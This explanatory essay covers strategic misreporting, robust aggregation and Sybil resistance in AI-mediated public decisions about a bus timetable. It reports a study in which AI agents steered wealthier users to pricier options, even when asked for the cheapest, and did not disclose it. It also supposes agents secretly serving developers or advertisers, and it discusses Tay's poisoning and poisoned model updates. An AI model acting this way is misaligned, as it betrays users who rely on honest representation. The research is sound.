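Neither version of generative social choice protects participants' privacy while the model writes the statements, because the model reads what each participant wrote. In a large city, though, a private version might produce statements that are nearly as good. With a million riders and 20 statements of equal length, only groups of at least 50,000 have a claim to a statement, and the noise added for privacy would hardly affect groups that large. Someone who needs a wheelchair ramp at one stop would get neither a statement nor a keyword, so she would need another way to tell the city, such as a request she chooses to send under her own name.

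## What if people or their agents misreport?

Suppose three riders tell the centre how late the last bus should run, on a scale from 0 for early evening to 10 for all night. They want 2, 4 and 9, and the centre takes the mean, 5. The third rider can raise the mean to 9 by reporting 21. If the centre rejects reports above 10, the third rider can raise it only to 5.33, by reporting 10.

The others can exaggerate too. If the first rider reports 0 and the third reports 10, the second can report 2 and bring the mean to 4. None of them could then do better by changing their own report. The result isn't bad, but all three reports are false, and they would mislead a centre that also used them to decide how many night drivers to hire.

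If the centre takes the median instead, the result is 4 however far the third rider exaggerates. The third rider could change it only by reporting less than 4, which would make the last bus even earlier. The first rider could only make the bus later, and the second already has what they want. Economists call a rule strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for such rules. The results a person could bring about by changing their own report form a menu, and under a strategyproof rule, reporting honestly always gives them their favourite item on it. With the median, the third rider's menu runs from 2 to 4, and an honest report produces a 4. With the capped mean, the menu runs from 2 to 5.33, but an honest report produces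 only a 5.

### What honesty costs

If each rider loses utility in proportion to the distance between the result and their favourite, no result has a lower total loss than the median. The three distances add up to 7 at the median and 8 at the mean. But a short wait may hardly matter while a long one makes somebody lose their job. If the loss grows with the square of the distance, the total is 29 at the median and only 26 at the mean.

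*Strategyproof Location on a Network and the mini-Sum-of-Squares Objective* (Feldman and Wilf, 2011) proves that the median's total squared distance is never more than twice the lowest possible, and that no strategyproof rule can guarantee a lower multiple without using chance. The median comes close to this limit when opinion splits almost evenly between two positions. If 51 riders want 0 and 49 want 10, the result is 0, just as it would be if the 49 had not reported.

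Feldman and Wilf's randomised rule improves the guarantee to 1.5. A coin toss decides whether it uses the mean or one randomly chosen person's report. If the third rider reports 10 instead of 9, the mean moves a third of a point towards them. But a randomly chosen report has a one in three chance of being theirs, which is now a full point too high. The two effects cancel, so exaggerating gains nothing. Despite its better guarantee, this rule can do worse than the median, because its expected total is always exactly 1.5 times the lowest possible. For the three riders, that is 39, compared with 29 for the median.

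The median also works only if the options lie on a line and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. A rider who has to meet either a 9 p.m. train or a midnight one doesn't meet the second condition, because they have two favourites with worse options in between.

### Gibbard's theorem

Whole timetables can rarely be ordered along a single line, and Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved an impossibility result for choices like these. If a procedure doesn't use chance, has at least three possible outcomes and has to work whatever people want, then either one person always decides the outcome, or somebody will sometimes have to guess what the others will do before choosing their best report. The theorem covers every kind of message, so the city can't avoid this result by asking for ratings or essays instead of votes.

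Some methods avoid this problem, but each has a drawback. A majority vote between two timetables is strategyproof, but somebody has to choose the two. Picking a rider at random and running that person's favourite timetable is also strategyproof, but few cities would accept it. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a centre can also settle many questions by separate yes-or-no votes if each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. Exaggerating then gains nothing because a vote doesn't record how strongly anyone feels.

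The centre needed that missing information in the example of two districts choosing between timetables A and B, where the majority's choice had less than half the total utility of the alternative. Separate votes also assume that the city can carry out any combination of answers, but it can't run both the early bus and the late bus if they need the same driver.

Software can work out the best lie for people who wouldn't bother to do so themselves. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple algorithm that quickly finds the false behaviour that benefits a person most under a common method of learning people's goals. A local agent could run such a calculation before every report.

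### Preferences shown through work

Fickinger and colleagues study multi-principal assistance games, in which one AI serves several people with different aims. The AI infers those aims by watching people act, then does whatever gives the group the highest total reward. Each person therefore has a reason to act as if they liked something more than they do.

Their remedy is to learn from actions that matter to people for their own sake. Suppose person $i$ first does some work for themselves and the AI then acts for the group. The person cares about

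$$\beta R_i(\text{own work}) + R_i(\text{the AI's action})$$

where $R_i$ is the reward that person gets and $\beta$ is the weight they put on their own work compared with the AI's action. In the simplest case, each of them takes one action, and rewards are whole numbers from 0 to $M$. Working on anything but a favourite task costs the person at least $\beta$, and misleading the AI can gain them at most $M$. If $\beta$ is greater than $M$, lying never pays, whatever rule the AI uses to combine people's aims.

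People's own work has to make up more than $M/(M+1)$ of the total weight. That is just over half if rewards are either 0 or 1, but about 91% if they run from 0 to 10. This is demanding, because people who earn 91% of the reward themselves don't need the AI very much. A smaller share still helps. In a vote among three people with three options, a third of all possible preferences could give a voter a reason to vote strategically when only the AI's choice mattered. When people's own work counted as much as the AI's choice, the share fell to a ninth.

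Fickinger and colleagues use Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, as their real-world example. Tay learned from the messages it received, and within 24 hours pranksters had taught it to make racist comments. Fickinger and colleagues argue this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such messages have consequences for the sender.

In the bus city, getting up at five every morning to catch the first bus is better evidence that someone values it than telling an agent they would. But there is no such evidence for a bus that doesn't run yet, and behaviour is hard to compare between riders, because an hour's wait may be much easier for a retired rider than for the nurse.

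People's work also tends to reveal only their favourite options. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total value, but neither person would choose it. Fickinger and colleagues suggest carrying out each person's choice only the first time they make it, so that people also reveal their second and third choices. For a large number of options $m$, the distortion of their method grows no faster than $\sqrt{m \log m}$.

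### Training on strategic choices

Developers who train chatbots on people's choices face this problem too. Pooling these choices ranks the options as the Borda count would, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that people can gain by misreporting once they understand the rule.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) considers $k$ people who each compare $n$ pairs of outcomes. Each person's utility is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, such as how early and how frequent the buses are, and training has to estimate the weights. The paper shows that one dishonest person can almost completely ruin the result of an existing method for combining diverse preferences. That person disagrees with everyone else and gains a large influence on the outcome by claiming to care intensely about a feature that matters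 to nobody.

A method that removes every incentive to lie can be just as bad. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method will in the worst case achieve no more than $1/k$ of the best possible total utility, where $k$ is the number of people. The proof treats the training method as a voting rule and applies Gibbard's theorem, which leaves two cases. Either the method always follows one person, when all the others may want the opposite, or it always chooses between the same two outcomes, which may both be worthless to everybody.

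They therefore settle for a method that is almost strategyproof.

1. Estimate each person's weights from their comparisons, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median of everyone's weights, and consider every median that the margins allow.
3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

The most that anyone can gain by lying is then roughly proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$, so four times as many comparisons halve it. This requires comparisons that cover every outcome a lie could bring about, as well as the best one. Leaving out constants and some smaller factors, the average utility per person falls short of the best possible by at most

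$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

The first term shrinks as more people take part, but the second grows. To keep the second term small, each person has to make more than $k^2$ comparisons, which means more than a million for a group of a thousand. The formula is an upper limit, so the real shortfall may be much smaller, but the limit does little to rule out a serious shortfall in a large city.

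The guarantee also assumes that the centre can adjust each feature without affecting the others, which isn't true of a city with a fixed number of drivers. And the proof relies on the median coming close to the mean in large groups. In the two-district example it doesn't, because the larger group's mild preference determines the median, however strongly the smaller group feels.

### Telling an agent less than everything

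People can also mislead the centre by leaving things out. In *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, the two friends who plan a weekend through AI representatives can't lie, but they choose how much to reveal. If someone wants $\theta$ and a typical person wants $\mu$, the representative reports on average

$$\lambda\theta + (1-\lambda)\mu$$

where $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1 as the person reveals more. Revealing more takes more effort, and in the model complete disclosure would take infinite effort, so nobody reveals everything.

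Suppose a typical person wants a 5, the friends want 8 and 9, and both reveal enough to make $\lambda$ one half. Their representatives report 6.5 and 7, so the plan is 6.75 instead of 8.5. Both friends want a higher number, but each can rely on the other to reveal more. If they want 2 and 8 instead, the representatives report 3.5 and 6.5, and the average is 5, the same as the friends would have agreed in person. Friends with opposite tastes also reveal more, because each has to counteract the other.

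When the friends send representatives, their combined loss from a plan they don't like is at least as large as if they had taken part themselves. But one friend may do better if their tastes are close to typical, because the other's incomplete representation moves the plan toward what the first friend wants. Representatives can also be worthwhile overall when attending in person takes a lot of effort.

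The model has only two people, but riders in a city would probably be more tempted to let others do the explaining, because one rider's disclosures hardly affect the timetable. If night workers, who share unusual needs, each tell an agent very little, the centre will receive thousands of reports that make them look like typical daytime riders.

### Agents that serve someone else

A strategyproof rule gives the nurse no reason to lie, but it can't stop her agent from departing from what she asked for, even if the agent understands her request.

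*Et Tu, Brute?* tested 13 models with identical requests from 32 invented users, who differed in wealth, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. The agents could look up facts about their user or read the user's email. They recommended options from fixed lists of 200 flights, health insurance plans or doctoral programmes in computer science. Eight of the models consistently steered wealthier users towards more expensive options. With Claude Opus 4.8, the price gap between wealthy and poor users was $198 for a flight, $284 a month for insurance and about $3,500 a year for a degree.

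That isn't necessarily disloyal, since wealthy people may prefer a more comfortable seat. The clearest failures came when users asked for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights that averaged $336 for wealthy users and $128 for poor ones. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the gap was only about $20. The agents rarely mentioned that they had considered anything besides price.

An exact price limit worked much better than a request in words, and brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models. Blocking access to financial information also removed most of the gap. Blocking information about the user's job didn't, because the agents could still find other signs of wealth. Riders might therefore benefit from giving their agents numerical limits, such as a maximum wait.

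These models favoured expensive options without being told to. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, worry about more deliberate influence. They argue that an agent may also serve "shadow principals", such as its developer, the platform it runs on or an advertiser, without its user noticing. As agents replace people as the readers of websites, companies may spend their advertising money on influencing agents instead. Stocker and Lehr also point out that users trust a better agent more, which leaves them more exposed if it acts against their interests. They provide no measurements, but companies' incentive to influence agents is easy to see.

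For example, a taxi company could give away a local agent that understates the demand for late buses. If it supplies the agents for the second and third riders in the opening example, and both agents report 0, the median falls from 4 to 0. A median resists extreme reports from a few agents, but a company that supplies more than half of the agents can set it to any value.

### False reports behind encryption

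Secure aggregation, which shows the centre only a total, makes false reports harder to notice. If the third rider reports 21 on the scale from 0 to 10, the total is 27. Three honest reports could also add up to 27, so the centre can't tell that one of them is above 10.

*Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) describes a remedy called a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Each agent would have to prove that its hidden number is between 0 and 10, which the third agent couldn't do for 21. Such proofs take extra computation, so practical systems keep the statements simple. They can also let a saboteur block the count. *Armadillo* (2025) examines an earlier protocol in which the server can detect a cheat but may then be unable to obtain a total.

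A rider who wants a 9 can report 10 and still prove that the report is within the limits. Because of those limits, one false report in a city of a million riders can move the mean by at most 0.00001. But if 10% of agents coordinate to report 10 instead of 5, the mean rises by half a point.

The city could get better protection by combining these tools. Each agent would add one hidden mark to a histogram of possible times and prove that it had added only one. The centre could then use the median, so no one would gain by exaggerating.

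Model updates are harder to check because they contain thousands of numbers or more. A common defence is to limit an update's overall size, although *ByzSFL* (2025) notes that encryption makes this harder to enforce. *SLVR* (2025) bases the limit on the median size of everyone's updates. It also tests each update on other participants' data, using cryptography to keep the data private. This test makes sense for recognising digits, where everyone should agree on the answer, but it could be unfair for preferences, because an honest update from the student might fail a test on night workers' choices.

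### When defences remove honest people

Engineers call a participant Byzantine if it may send anything, through malice or malfunction. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) lists the usual defences, which replace a simple average of updates with something less sensitive to outliers. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values before averaging the rest. A rule called Krum chooses the update closest to its nearest neighbours.

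These rules can exclude honest minorities. Suppose 90 riders want a 3 and 10 night workers want a 9. The mean is 3.6, but a trimmed mean that drops the top and bottom tenth removes all the night workers' reports and gives 3. It would do the same if attackers had sent the 9s, and no calculation could tell the two cases apart because the numbers are identical.

*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) explains why robust rules work less well when honest participants differ. These rules assume that honest values lie close together, so a liar can only shift the result from one honest value to another nearby. When honest values are far apart, the same shift does much more damage. In the paper's experiments, several auditors checked whether a model treated groups equally, and some of them lied. Two robust averaging methods broke down as the honest auditors' questions became more varied.

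One response is to blend reports before applying the robust rule, for example by averaging each with its nearest neighbours, so that honest differences stand out less. But according to *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026), this takes more computation and can reduce the share of attackers the rule withstands.

*Fairis* (2026) considers attackers who make a model unfair to some group while barely changing its overall accuracy. Their updates look normal, so defences that search for outliers miss them. A city that relied on such defences could throw out the nurse's honest report and keep a skilful attacker's.

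For preferences, limiting each person's influence seems better than discarding unusual reports. If each report is capped at 10, the ten night workers still raise the mean from 3 to 3.6, which is their fair share of influence. Ten attackers who all reported 10 could raise it only to 3.7.

But the limit has to apply to people, not to amounts of data. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* points out that when robust rules give more weight to participants with more data, the rules' resistance depends on the attackers' share of the data instead of the number of attackers. One hospital with a large enough share of the data could then overturn the result. A few agents in the bus city could do the same by claiming to have recorded an enormous number of choices.

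### One person, many agents

Limits per person don't work if one person can pose as many. If the third rider in the opening example registers two extra agents that also report 9, the five reports are 2, 4, 9, 9 and 9, and the median jumps from 4 to 9. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. It also works if the system picks a report at random, because it raises the third rider's chance of deciding the outcome from one third to three fifths. Quantity mattered in Tay's case too, since Fickinger and colleagues note that the pranksters' messages were extreme in number as well as content.

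Checking that each phone is a genuine device stops someone from simulating a million phones on a server. But one person can buy five phones, and a couple may share one. The city could instead give each resident a single digital credential, perhaps when they show identification at a ticket office.

To keep reports anonymous, the office can sign the credential without seeing its contents, like signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The agent can later prove it holds a signed credential without revealing which one. For each vote, the agent calculates a code from the credential and the date. Two reports made with one credential in the same vote carry the same code, so the centre can reject the second. Codes from different votes look unrelated, so nobody can use them to follow a rider from one vote to the next.

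Managing the credentials is harder than the cryptography. Riders can sell their credentials or hand them over under pressure from an employer or relative. Strict identity checks would exclude people without documents or a fixed address, some of whom may depend on buses the most. The office could also issue credentials to people who don't exist. It should therefore be independent of whoever sets the timetable, and publish how many credentials it has issued so that outsiders can compare the number with the population.

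Even a perfect credential proves only that a real person is behind each agent. A taxi company's free agent could have 600,000 real users and pass every check while underreporting their interest in buses. To detect this, the city could compare reports from similar riders whose agents come from different suppliers. If the taxi company's agent reported far less interest in late buses among night workers than other agents did, someone should ask those riders directly.
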